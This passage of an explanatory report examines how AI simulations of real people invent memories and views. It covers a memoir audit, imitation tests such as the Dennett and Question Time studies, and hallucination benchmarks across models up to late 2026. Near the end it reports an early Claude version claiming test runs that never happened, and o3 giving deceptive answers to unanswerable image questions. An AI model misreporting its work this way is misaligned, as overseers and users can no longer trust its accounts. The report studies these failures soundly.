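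The repetition helps a builder, who can confirm one falsehood and then search the whole text for it. A person still has to read the matches. The search for the adult car crash also returned the entry for May 30, one of the twelve verified days, which described the real teenage accident.

Most of the verified days concern Renze's working life, which is well documented. Three mention that she was employee number eight at the note-taking company Evernote, and two mention its hundred-millionth user. Some are hardly scenes. For example, "Downsizing a house to a sailboat forced ruthless minimalism" gives a biographical fact and a lesson, which require no dialogue or witness. The most detailed verified entry describes a job interview at Kodak, where the interviewer asked how many gas stations there were in the United States.

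The models could have learned such facts from the example days, from what Renze typed during the chats, or from pretraining. St. John's College's page on Renze's memoir, *Birth of a Unicorn*, describes it as an insider's story of a famous Silicon Valley company, and the book site Reedsy dates its publication to November 2020. The same prompt might produce even fewer verified days for someone with no published memoir.

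### How well the raters agreed

Two more raters, both language models, each labelled a separate sample of 60 days. The first had seen the audit's overall counts, and the second had seen nothing of the audit. On whether a day was verified, the first agreed with the original label on 57 days (95.0%) and the second on 59 (98.3%).

Verified days are so rare that these percentages can be high even when raters disagree about which days are verified. The second rater called no day verified, so labeling all 60 days "not verified" without reading them would have produced the same agreement with the original audit. In the first rater's sample, four days were marked verified by the rater or the original audit, but only one by both. The re-ratings are therefore good evidence that corroborated scenes are rare, but poor evidence that the audit picked the right twelve.

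On all four verdicts, exact agreement fell to 63.3% for the first rater and 81.7% for the second. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance from how often each rater uses each label, then kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The first rater used "weak" and "unverified" 26 times each, and the original audit had used them 35 and 20 times on the same days. With the two rarer labels included, chance alone would produce agreement on about 40.2% of days, so

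$$\kappa=\frac{0.633-0.402}{1-0.402}\approx 0.387.$$

For the second rater, kappa was 0.573. By the usual conventions, these values count as fair and moderate.

Of the first rater's 22 disagreements with the audit, 13 were between "weak" and "unverified". One of these was over the January 22 entry, which includes the sentence "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks." The record fully documents the job at Evernote but never mentions 80-hour weeks. The original audit labelled the day unverified because nothing in the record supported the claim. Both new raters labelled it weak because Evernote was a real setting. The rubric allows either label because it doesn't define "setting".

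Renze later proposed a tie-break but did not apply it to the published labels. A day would be labeled weak only if a specific, datable person or thing from the record appears inside the scene, and an employer's name in the background would not be enough. Under that rule, January 22 would be unverified. Checking each claim separately avoids the problem, because "Renze worked at Evernote" is supported and "she worked 80-hour weeks" is not.

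The share of weak days is therefore uncertain. The first rater gave that label to 43% of its sample and the second to 82%. Renze regards the contradicted share as more secure, but the first rater's labels cast some doubt on that too. That rater marked six days as contradicted where the audit had marked two, and only one day was on both lists, so the 5.2% is better treated as a rough figure.

### The same days with 2026 models

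Renze repeated the test in August 2026 to see whether newer models did better. She drew 60 days at random and sent the archived prompt and each day's quotation to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a further run, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from the corpus and instructions to use only corroborated material, to say when it did not know, and to invent no employers, events, people or dates. Raters then labelled the resulting 180 entries and the 60 originals without knowing which model had written each one. Renze had discarded a first round of labels because the agent that made them had also generated the entries and knew which were which.

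| Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Contradicted | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 originals | 1 | 16 | 43 | 0 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no corpus | 0 | 1 | 59 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no corpus | 0 | 14 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with excerpts | 10 | 26 | 24 | 0 | 83.3% |

Without the corpus, the two newer models produced no corroborated scene in 120 attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* calls the model "our most factual model yet" and reports that its claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, on prompts where users had flagged errors. The two results are compatible, because better recall of facts doesn't help a model describe a private scene that nobody has told it about. But neither model was the strongest available. According to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026), Sonnet 5 was a cheaper model that approached the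 performance of Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's most powerful class was by then GPT-5.6. The comparison with 2025 is also loose, because the original entries came from days of guided chat and the new ones from single requests.

The excerpts raised the number of verified days from zero to ten, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0013). They also changed the kind of failure. Without them, GPT-5.4 wrote 59 generic anecdotes unconnected to Renze's life and one unsupported scene in a real setting. With them, it wrote 26 unsupported scenes in real settings. The same rater labelled both sets, so the change is unlikely to come from raters applying different standards. The excerpts supplied true material for some days, but for many others they gave unsupported scenes a more convincing background.

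The 83.3% is still weak evidence of how well grounding can work, because the search for excerpts was crude. It took up to six keywords from the day's quotation, counted how often they appeared in each line of the corpus, and returned the six best-scoring three-line windows. For a quotation about patience, that search finds lines containing the word "patience", which may be unrelated to any occasion when Renze was patient. A better search might have found a suitable episode, or shown that there was none.

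The raters could miss evidence elsewhere in the corpus because they saw only excerpts, which the same keyword method selected using words from each entry. They marked no contradictions in the 240 entries, although the original audit's rate would predict about three among the 60 original entries alone. The method may also have favoured the grounded entries, because a keyword search more easily finds the matching passage for text that borrows words from the corpus. In the other direction, the raters were told to label an entry unverified if it asserted nothing checkable, so if GPT-5.4 followed its instructions and admitted that it had no story for a day, the entry would count as a failure. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model invented something, even for the run with excerpts.

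### One author, one life

The audit covers one person, so its interval of 94.4% to 98.1% reflects only the number of days and can't be used to estimate the rate for anyone else. Renze is both the subject and the author, so she had unusual access to the facts but also an interest in the result. She published the date and verdict for all 366 days, but withheld the entries and her notes on the evidence because they would spread false stories about a named person. Outsiders can therefore recompute the percentages but can't check whether the verdicts are right.

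Language models made nearly all of the labels, and they may miss the same errors, so their agreement does not prove the labels correct. Renze suggests a blinded human check as the next step, and she is the obvious person to do it, but the book could affect her memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), participants watched a video of a car accident involving a pedestrian and then read an AI-generated summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary recalled the accident less accurately than those who read an accurate one. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review of experiments that suggest invented events to people, reports that few participants may form full false memories, but that personal details, such as photographs of familiar people, strengthen the feeling of remembering. A scene with Renze's real colleagues and boat supplies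 such details. She made only four rulings, so any effect on the 96.7% must be tiny. The risk matters more for a builder who follows her policy of letting the subject's word override every other source. It would be safer to ask for the subject's account of an event before showing them the model's version.

The task itself also pushed the models to invent, because it required an anecdote to suit each of 366 quotations, and few people have that many documented stories on prescribed themes. A simulation that answers ordinary questions, and may abstain, could fail much less often. When no verified anecdote fits, Renze's remedy is to have the page rewritten to keep the reflection and drop the scene. She has not yet measured how readers respond to those pages.

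None of these limits makes it likely that the generated scenes were real memories. When models from two companies, in 2025 and 2026, had to narrate a life without its record, they almost never produced a scene that a rater could corroborate. That conclusion holds for this subject and task, and it doesn't depend on how a rater separates "weak" from "unverified" scenes. Supplying excerpts also seems to help, though one crude search on 60 days can't show how much.

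## Why readers' judgement cannot replace a check against the record

Renze could compare every day of the memoir with an archive of her own life. Most people who judge a simulation have no such archive, so they read an answer and decide whether it sounds like the person. Researchers have turned that judgement into a formal test, and builders can easily mistake a pass for proof that the simulation is accurate.

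### The imitation test

Alan Turing proposed the original version of the Turing test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, say the test measures "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. More narrowly, they say it measures a model's ability to deceive.

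*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) adapts the imitation game to a specific individual. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator who knows the person chats for up to ten minutes with that person and an impersonator, then guesses which is real. The impersonator can be a friend or a language model that draws on the person's old messages.

An interrogator trying to pick out the simulation judges whether the person could have written the answer. An invented anecdote can be entirely in character, so a simulation can fool even a friend while making false claims about the person's life. A builder would like this test because it needs no source corpus or labelling of claims and produces a single percentage.

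The rules of the game make it even less useful for finding fabrications. Wellyanto and colleagues wanted to prevent questions that would settle a round at once, such as what the interrogator gave the person for their last birthday. They therefore set hypothetical topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and in the all-human rounds they warned players that unrelated personal questions would disqualify them. These rules improve the conversation but remove the questions most likely to draw out invented memories. Few people have a recorded view on such topics, so most of what the players write is projection.

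### The Dennett experiment

The best-known test of this kind dates from 2022, when Schwitzgebel and colleagues used a GPT-3 model they had fine-tuned on Daniel Dennett's works. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so the scores are of historical interest, but the individual answers still show what the judges missed.

Dennett wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of ten philosophical questions. The researchers put the same questions to the model and, for each one, kept the first four outputs that were long enough and did not contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett". These rules excluded about a third of the outputs. The researchers did not select for quality, but they trimmed the four outputs to roughly the length of Dennett's answer. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

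| Group | Participants | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 48% |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 24% |
| Random guessing | – | 20% |

The experts scored 51%, when the researchers had expected 80%. That was far better than chance, so the experts knew something useful about how Dennett wrote and thought. But about half the time they attributed a machine's paragraph to him, even though his real answer was on the same screen. Users of a finished simulation have no real answer to compare with the machine's.

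Schwitzgebel and colleagues also checked whether the model was repeating its training text. They ran the answers through the plagiarism checker Turnitin, searched them for six-word strings that also appeared in Dennett's works, and found no substantial copying. This made the imitation more impressive, but it also meant that Dennett had not written the convincing paragraphs.

The hardest question for the experts was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 chose a machine answer that included the sentence "I think that some of the robots we've built already do." Only five chose Dennett's real answer, that "these smart machines don't have beliefs" because they are not autonomous agents. The most popular answer therefore conflicted with Dennett's own.

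The experts' mistake was reasonable, because they relied on a fair summary of Dennett's published views. *Results* (2022), Schwitzgebel's account of the experiment on his blog Splintered Mind, explains that some of Dennett's early work suggests a willingness to ascribe beliefs to machines. Dennett also told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, since he does regard chess computers as very limited agents of a sort. A checker with the texts could at least have seen that the new answer differed from the early work.

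In one machine answer on free will, Dennett was working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, due out the following year, but the book had been published in 2003. Anyone can find this error in a library catalogue without knowing Dennett's style. Dennett's real answer ended with a joke about having to institutionalise the questioner, which some of the blog's readers mistook for a machine suddenly changing the subject. Other readers found clues unrelated to his views, such as the real Dennett's use of first names for people he knew. That clue helps identify the real answer, but it doesn't show which of the other four misstate Dennett's philosophy.

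In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett said that most of the machine answers were "pretty good", a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong, and a few of the best said something he "would sign on to without further ado". The last group were good projections, but Dennett's willingness to sign a statement after reading it doesn't mean that he had made it before. The experts could not have sorted the answers as he did. Anna Strasser, one of the researchers, told Vice that some of a model's output will be false and that users don't know which parts.

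Schwitzgebel stressed that this was not a Turing test, since the experts saw only single paragraphs. He had no doubt that a longer conversation would have exposed the model.

### The Question Time study

In a larger study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took 520 answers given by 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures on the BBC programme *Question Time*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each audience question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that speaker in about 200 words. In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated real and generated answers, believing that all of them came from the programme. "Authenticity" meant how likely it was that the speaker had really said the words.

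The paper reports the differences as a rank-biserial correlation. For a comparison of paired answers, the researchers rank the pairs by the size of the difference in rating. If $W_{+}$ is the sum of the ranks where the generated answer did better and $W_{-}$ the sum where the real one did, then

$$r=\frac{W_{+}-W_{-}}{W_{+}+W_{-}}.$$

A value of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means that the generated answer won every untied pair. The table omits the paper's minus signs, which reflect only the order of comparison. Every value shows a preference for the generated answers.

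| What the raters saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, real or generated | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Both answers side by side | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| One answer and the speaker's biography | 0.25 | – | – |

The simulated answers' advantage in coherence is not surprising, since the panellists were speaking live on television. Herbold told 404 Media, in *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, that the coherence comparison was "a bit unfair", but called the authenticity result "really surprising". The simulated answers had a large advantage in authenticity only when raters saw one answer without a biography. The advantage was weak in the other two conditions, though the real answers were never rated more authentic.

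Raters paid attention to who was supposed to be speaking. When Herbold and colleagues attributed real answers to randomly chosen wrong speakers, authenticity ratings fell (r = 0.39 compared with the right speaker), but not very far. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), gives average ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, of 0.65 for generated answers, 0.46 for real answers, and 0.09 for real answers under the wrong name. On average, raters were neutral about this last group, although every answer in it was falsely attributed.

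The generated answers also often differed from what the panellists had said. Raters who saw both versions judged about half the pairs to be different in content and about a third to be similar, and these judgements had almost no relation to the authenticity ratings. The researchers then read 50 of the 255 pairs that raters had found different. In 13, the model took a different position from the panellist, which suggests that about 13% of all the generated answers did so. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 8% to 19%, or higher if the model also changed the panellist's position in pairs that raters did not mark as different. In another 14 pairs, the panellist had avoided the question and the model answered it. This helps to explain the high marks for relevance, but a simulation that answers a question the politician declined to answer misrepresents what happened.

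GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and is far behind the models of late 2026. Newer models are probably at least as convincing, but the study can't show whether they would match the panellists' real positions more often. The prompt also contained nothing the speakers had said, so the study did not test simulations that draw on a source corpus.

### An answer that the data did not contain

Raters in these studies had at least some chance of knowing the speaker's views. In *You Always Get an Answer*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) studied users who had much less information than the system. Their 54 participants, mostly researchers and engineers, questioned "Linda" or "Mark", chat personas built from a Pew Research survey of about 10,000 Americans. Neither is a real, named individual, so the study is only indirect evidence about simulations of real people.

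Participants had to answer seven questions, one of which was how the persona felt about generative AI in social media writing, a topic the survey did not cover. The system gave a plausible invented answer to 28 of the 54 participants (52%). Of those 28, 16 then marked a wrong answer on their task sheet, compared with one of the other 26. The researchers found no sign that profession, or experience with personas or chatbots, made a difference, but with so few participants they could have missed a moderate effect.

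In half of the 28 cases, the system's output included a notice that the survey lacked the information, but still gave related opinions. A clear notice seems to help. With a notice, 6 of 39 participants answered wrongly, compared with 11 of 15 without one.

The figure of 16 may overstate how many people were fooled. The right choice on the task sheet was "No answer", and the researchers counted "Not sure" as wrong because that option meant the persona was unsure. One participant said aloud, "It has no specific information so I'm not sure." Someone who reasons like this has noticed that the information is missing, even if they then choose "Not sure".

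Someone talking to a simulation of a real person may know that person's politics well, but they often can't check a story about the person's first job, just as Kaate's participants couldn't check Linda's opinion.

### What the reader is responding to

A reader judges the text using what they already know about the person, and neither the text nor that knowledge shows where a particular sentence came from. If one anecdote comes from a letter and the model made up another in the same style, a reader who has never seen the letter can't tell which one is made up.

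What readers can judge is plausibility, and whether that is useful depends on how plausible the false statements are. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{sounds right})}{P(\text{generated}\mid\text{sounds right})}=\frac{P(\text{sounds right}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{sounds right}\mid\text{generated})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{generated})}.$$

Language models are designed to produce plausible text. In the *Question Time* study, generated answers got higher authenticity ratings than real ones, which suggests that the first fraction on the right is below 1. A rater who found an answer convincing should therefore have become slightly less confident that the speaker had said it. When fakes are usually clumsy, by contrast, the fraction is well above 1, and an answer that sounds right is probably real.

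Generated answers appeal to readers partly because they are fluent. Herbold and colleagues compared the style of real and generated answers and found that the generated ones had a more varied vocabulary and repeated far more of the question's words, while real speakers said "I think" much more often. An automatic classifier could separate the two with 89% accuracy, but raters who read the same text preferred the generated answers. Fine-tuning on an author's books can make the voice even more appealing, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is true.

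Raters also judge a simulation by the person's public image. GPT-4 Turbo worked from a Wikipedia paragraph and what it had learned about the speaker in training. The raters' impressions came from much the same public sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Thomas (2026) suggests in a conference talk, *The Miranda Hypothesis*, that this can become circular, because models learn from a mixture of documents and later portrayals, and raters who know the same portrayals may reward the version they recognise.

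Thomas's main example is a simulation of Abraham Lincoln whose prompt set the date as 1847 but supplied no documents. Asked when a president may go to war without Congress, the simulated Lincoln defended decisive action in emergencies and appealed to the preservation of the Union. That answer fits the Lincoln most people know from the Civil War, but in the late 1840s he was a congressman who opposed President Polk's war with Mexico. In a letter of February 1848, he argued that the power to make war belonged with Congress so that no one man could drag the country into war.

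Thomas has proposed an experiment to test this idea but has not reported any results. The scoring scheme gives 40% of the marks for avoiding anachronism, 35% for agreement with documents and 25% for plausibility in context. Sounding like the period earns no marks, so that a convincing style can't make up for an argument the person would not have made at the time.

### Friends, experts and the person concerned

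Some evidence suggests that people who know the person well would do better than the judges in these studies. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built simulations from ten years of one volunteer's private messages, then asked seven friends and five strangers to rank the volunteer's real replies alongside simulated ones. The strangers preferred some of the simulated replies to the real ones, while the friends put the real replies first most often.

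That result comes from one volunteer, a few judges and a small model with 7 billion parameters. It also shows whether judges can recognise a person's real reply more than whether they can tell if a statement is true. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer and the best-ranked simulation both preferred big ones, so a friend who picked the real reply was probably responding to its wording.

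Friends did less well in the Personal Imitation Game, where they could hold a conversation. They chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, that result is compatible with guessing, and also with being right about four times in five. In ten more rounds, the system took the real person's place and a friend impersonated that person. Judges chose the system in seven of these, which is also compatible with guessing. The real person was absent from these rounds, so every choice credited that person with words they had not written.

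The Dennett experts knew the philosopher's work about as well as anyone could, but they scored only three percentage points above the blog's readers. In the *Question Time* study, ratings from people familiar with the speaker followed almost the same distribution as everyone else's. Specialists are much more useful when they can consult the documents. A historian who doubts the simulated Lincoln knows to look for the 1848 letter, which settles the matter.

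The remaining possible judge is the simulated person, if living. *CogniPair* (2025) had 20 people watch recordings of their own AI "twins" on simulated speed dates. On average they rated the twin's behaviour 5.6 out of 7 for fidelity, which was fairly generous given that they agreed with its choices only 74% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people only imperfectly reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

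Only the person being simulated can still say whether an event happened or whether they ever held a view. To find out, the builder has to ask about the past, with a question such as "Did you say this, and where?" The reply may lead to a document that someone else can check. Asking "Does this sound like you?" instead invites the kind of approval that Dennett gave to the best machine answers.

A builder can use imitation tests to estimate how likely users are to notice a mistake. If friends and experts can't distinguish the simulation from the person, ordinary users won't catch its fabrications, so the builder has to find them before release.

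## Choosing a model: whether more capable models invent less

A more capable model could leave a builder fewer fabrications to find before release by knowing more about the simulated person, by abstaining more reliably when it has no answer, or by continuing to abstain while it plays the part. These abilities don't have to improve together. A model can learn many new facts about a politician and still invent answers to questions those facts don't cover. In most published tests, the model answers factual questions in its ordinary role as an assistant. These tests measure knowledge and sometimes abstention, but give little information about how the model behaves in character.

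### PersonQA and the models of early 2025

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had twice the hallucination rate of the older o1 on these questions. Both models are long out of date, but the results show how much a hallucination rate depends on how often a model attempts an answer.

OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates for PersonQA are probably both shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the remainder. OpenAI's definitions don't give a denominator for either figure. *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (Willison, 2025) quotes them from the document OpenAI published with the models. Accuracy is whether the model answered correctly, and the hallucination rate comes from "checking how often the model hallucinated". OpenAI also wrote that PersonQA measures accuracy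 "on attempted answers", which suggests that abstentions are left out. But right and wrong answers would then have to add up to 100%, and for o1 they add up to 63%. OpenAI described another test, SimpleQA, in nearly the same words, and its published figures for that test add up to 100% only when abstentions are included.

On that reading, the error rate per attempted answer is wrong answers divided by right and wrong answers combined. For o1, it is 16/(47 + 16), or about 25%.

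| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither (implied) | Wrong, per attempted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

For every 100 questions about people, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 "tends to make more claims overall". Willison doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines, and the breakdown partly supports him. The error rate across all questions doubled, but the error rate per attempt rose by less than half. A simulation built on o3 would still have had more true details and more false ones than one built on o1.

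The smaller o4-mini did worse on both measures, which OpenAI had expected because smaller models have less world knowledge. OpenAI had no settled explanation for o3's result and wrote that more research was needed.

### Why scoring favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues' general explanation for why models guess is that most tests give no credit for abstaining. On such a test, a model never scores lower by guessing than by abstaining. OpenAI's summary of their work compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

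| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above the newer model, although o4-mini gave far more wrong answers. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 99 and got 24 right and 75 wrong. The newer model attempted 48 and got 22 right and 26 wrong, so it was still wrong slightly more than half the time when it answered.

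Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalise confident errors more than abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, which is better than abstaining only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

When $c=0$, guessing always raises the expected score, but when $c=1$ it does so only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. A builder who thinks one invented memory does as much harm as nine true ones do good should set $c=9$, and would want the model to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. On PersonQA, $c=1$ is enough to reverse the order of the top two models, with o1 scoring 31 points and o3 scoring 26.

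A model doesn't need to be powerful to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether that is enough to answer. The same difficulty arises with people whose names a model recognises, because it has to separate what its training data contained about them from what is merely plausible.

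### Biographies and missing information

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much larger improvement in longer answers. OpenAI used FActScore's requests for biographies and LongFact's requests for detailed accounts of particular people, places or broader concepts. It had o3 list the factual claims in each answer, and another instance of o3 then searched the web and marked every claim true, false or unsure. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web browsing. This meant o3 was also judging its own answers, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because a judge with the same weaknesses as o3 would tend to miss o3's errors.

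On SimpleQA without web access, the same two models were far closer. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions and o3 to 46%, with almost identical accuracy (55% and 54%). One likely reason for the difference is that a model writing a biography chooses what to include, so a more careful model can leave out a doubtful date. On SimpleQA the questioner chooses the fact. Someone interviewing a simulation also chooses the topic, and may well ask about a schoolteacher or a quarrel the model has no information about. The fivefold improvement therefore probably overstates the improvement to expect in interviews.

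OpenAI had also tried to train GPT-5 to admit when a task was impossible, by giving it broken tools, missing files and other insoluble problems and rewarding it for saying it couldn't do the job. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable and badly posed questions, the share that the model correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. So abstention improved most in situations close to the ones OpenAI had trained on. A builder can't assume that this training also covered questions about a person whose records the model has never seen.

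Most simulated people will be less well known than the subjects of a biography benchmark. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus tested this case using only himself as the subject. He asked roughly 30 models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements himself.

| Developer | False statements in the biography |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 7; GPT-4o: 2; o4-mini: 7; GPT-5: 0; GPT-5.1: 2; GPT-5.2: 0 |
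| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0; Claude Opus 4: 2; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0; Claude Opus 4.5: 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1; Gemini 3 Pro: 4 |
| xAI | Grok 3: 4; Grok 4: 9 |

OpenAI's more capable models generally invent less, but this is less true of Google's and xAI's. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Grok 4 did worse than Grok 3. Gemini 3 Pro invented a postdoctoral position at McGill and the name of a research group, and Grok 4 added awards and an interest in photography. Filling out an anecdote in a simulation requires the same sorts of plausible detail.

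The error counts are too small to rank the models. Monperrus asked each model once, and the longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest, so a model could make no errors by writing very little. GPT-5 nano made no errors, but it also wrote the shortest answer. Still, without any special instructions, several models wrote an accurate biography of someone who could not have appeared much in their training data.

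### The record to late 2026

The series of tests about people becomes hard to follow after GPT-5. The baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) do not include PersonQA, SimpleQA or any biographies. In September 2026, OpenAI gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed these figures in its announcement to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI had published "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. The rate fell by a factor of about three according to the first pair of figures and nearly five according to the second, but without a description of the questions,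 no one can say how much of that drop would apply to questions about a person.

The best independent record comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of subject knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The company Artificial Analysis runs it on new models. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so the score corresponds to $c=1$. In November 2025, even the best models scored just above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The improvement is larger than the difference between these scores, because a revision in October had removed questions that had become too easy.

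If a model has both an accuracy score and a net score, its share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its net score. The following figures combine Artificial Analysis' March 2026 accuracy score for Gemini 3.1 Pro with its net scores from April, and also include its September and December results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
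| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March and April) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December, revised test) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last column shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. It differs from the rate in PersonQA, which seems to be a share of all questions, and from the rate in OpenAI's biography test, which is a share of claims. On the same answers, GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86% by one of these definitions and 37% by another, so comparing models across announcements requires checking what each rate is a share of.

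The models' factual recall has clearly improved, and Claude Fable 5.2 gives about half as many wrong answers as Claude Fable 5.1. But progress on errors has been less steady than progress on recall. Claude Fable 5.1 had considerably better recall than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave slightly more wrong answers. In the summer, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. Between April and December, most of the fall in wrong answers from GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 came from an increase in right answers. The share of answers that were neither right nor wrong rose only from 6% to 9%.

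That matters to a builder because no amount of general knowledge will supply a private conversation that nobody wrote down. For such questions the only improvement that helps is in abstention, and on this test two versions of Google's Gemini 4 are far ahead of the other leading models. Their hallucination rate is 4% by Artificial Analysis' definition, so they gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. They also know less than Claude Fable 5.2, or answer less of what they know. Neither is among the top three for net score, where third place is 64. If $a$ is the share of right answers, then

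$$a-0.04(1-a)\leq 0.64,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a\leq 65\%.$$

That looks like a good trade-off for a simulation that will take its facts from the source corpus. But a low rate doesn't by itself prove that a model is good. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost everything.

Anthropic's own evaluations show that a new version of a model can be less cautious than the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score stayed about level. The same change occurred from o1 to o3, but was much larger. In July, Anthropic had reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 was unsure of an answer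 but gave it confidently.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every invention, either. In a coding session where it couldn't run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though there had been no runs. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions, and the descriptions for this passage included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". If they are accurate, the model's internal activity already represented that the test had never happened, and the model wrote the sentence anyway because test results belong at the end of such a reply. This is the same kind of claim as the hundred imaginary trials that Gwern warned about, and a model with better factual recall could still make it.

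### Strong role-players and reliability

Whether a model stays cautious when playing a character is a separate question, and there is much less evidence on it. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to compare models on both role-play and hallucination. The study put 20 characters into group conversations based on scenes from books. Half were "established" characters, which models know from training, and half were "synthesized" ones, which exist only in the prompt. For each of about 7,000 turns, GPT-4.1 compared a model's reply with one GPT-4.1 had written itself.

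The strongest role-players tended to hallucinate more. DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score in Chinese but a high hallucination rate, while GPT-4o hallucinated little but was a weak role-player. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on had the best balance of role-play quality and low hallucination. All the Qwen3 models hallucinated more when they reasoned before replying, although reasoning nearly always raised their role-play scores. Larger Qwen3 models did not consistently hallucinate less than smaller ones.

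How far this result can be trusted depends partly on how Wu and colleagues counted hallucinations. GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning as it compared each pair of replies, and a second model searched that reasoning for words related to hallucination. The rate is how often such words appeared; Wu and colleagues did not check the replies against a record. For established characters they counted only turns that called for general knowledge, and for synthesized characters only turns that depended on the context. An invented memory would therefore be counted only if GPT-4.1 noticed and mentioned it. The reasoning also discusses two replies at once, so the second model has to work out which one a criticism refers to. Human annotators agreed moderately well with GPT-4.1's scores, with an average correlation of 0.63, but this comparison did not test the hallucination counts.

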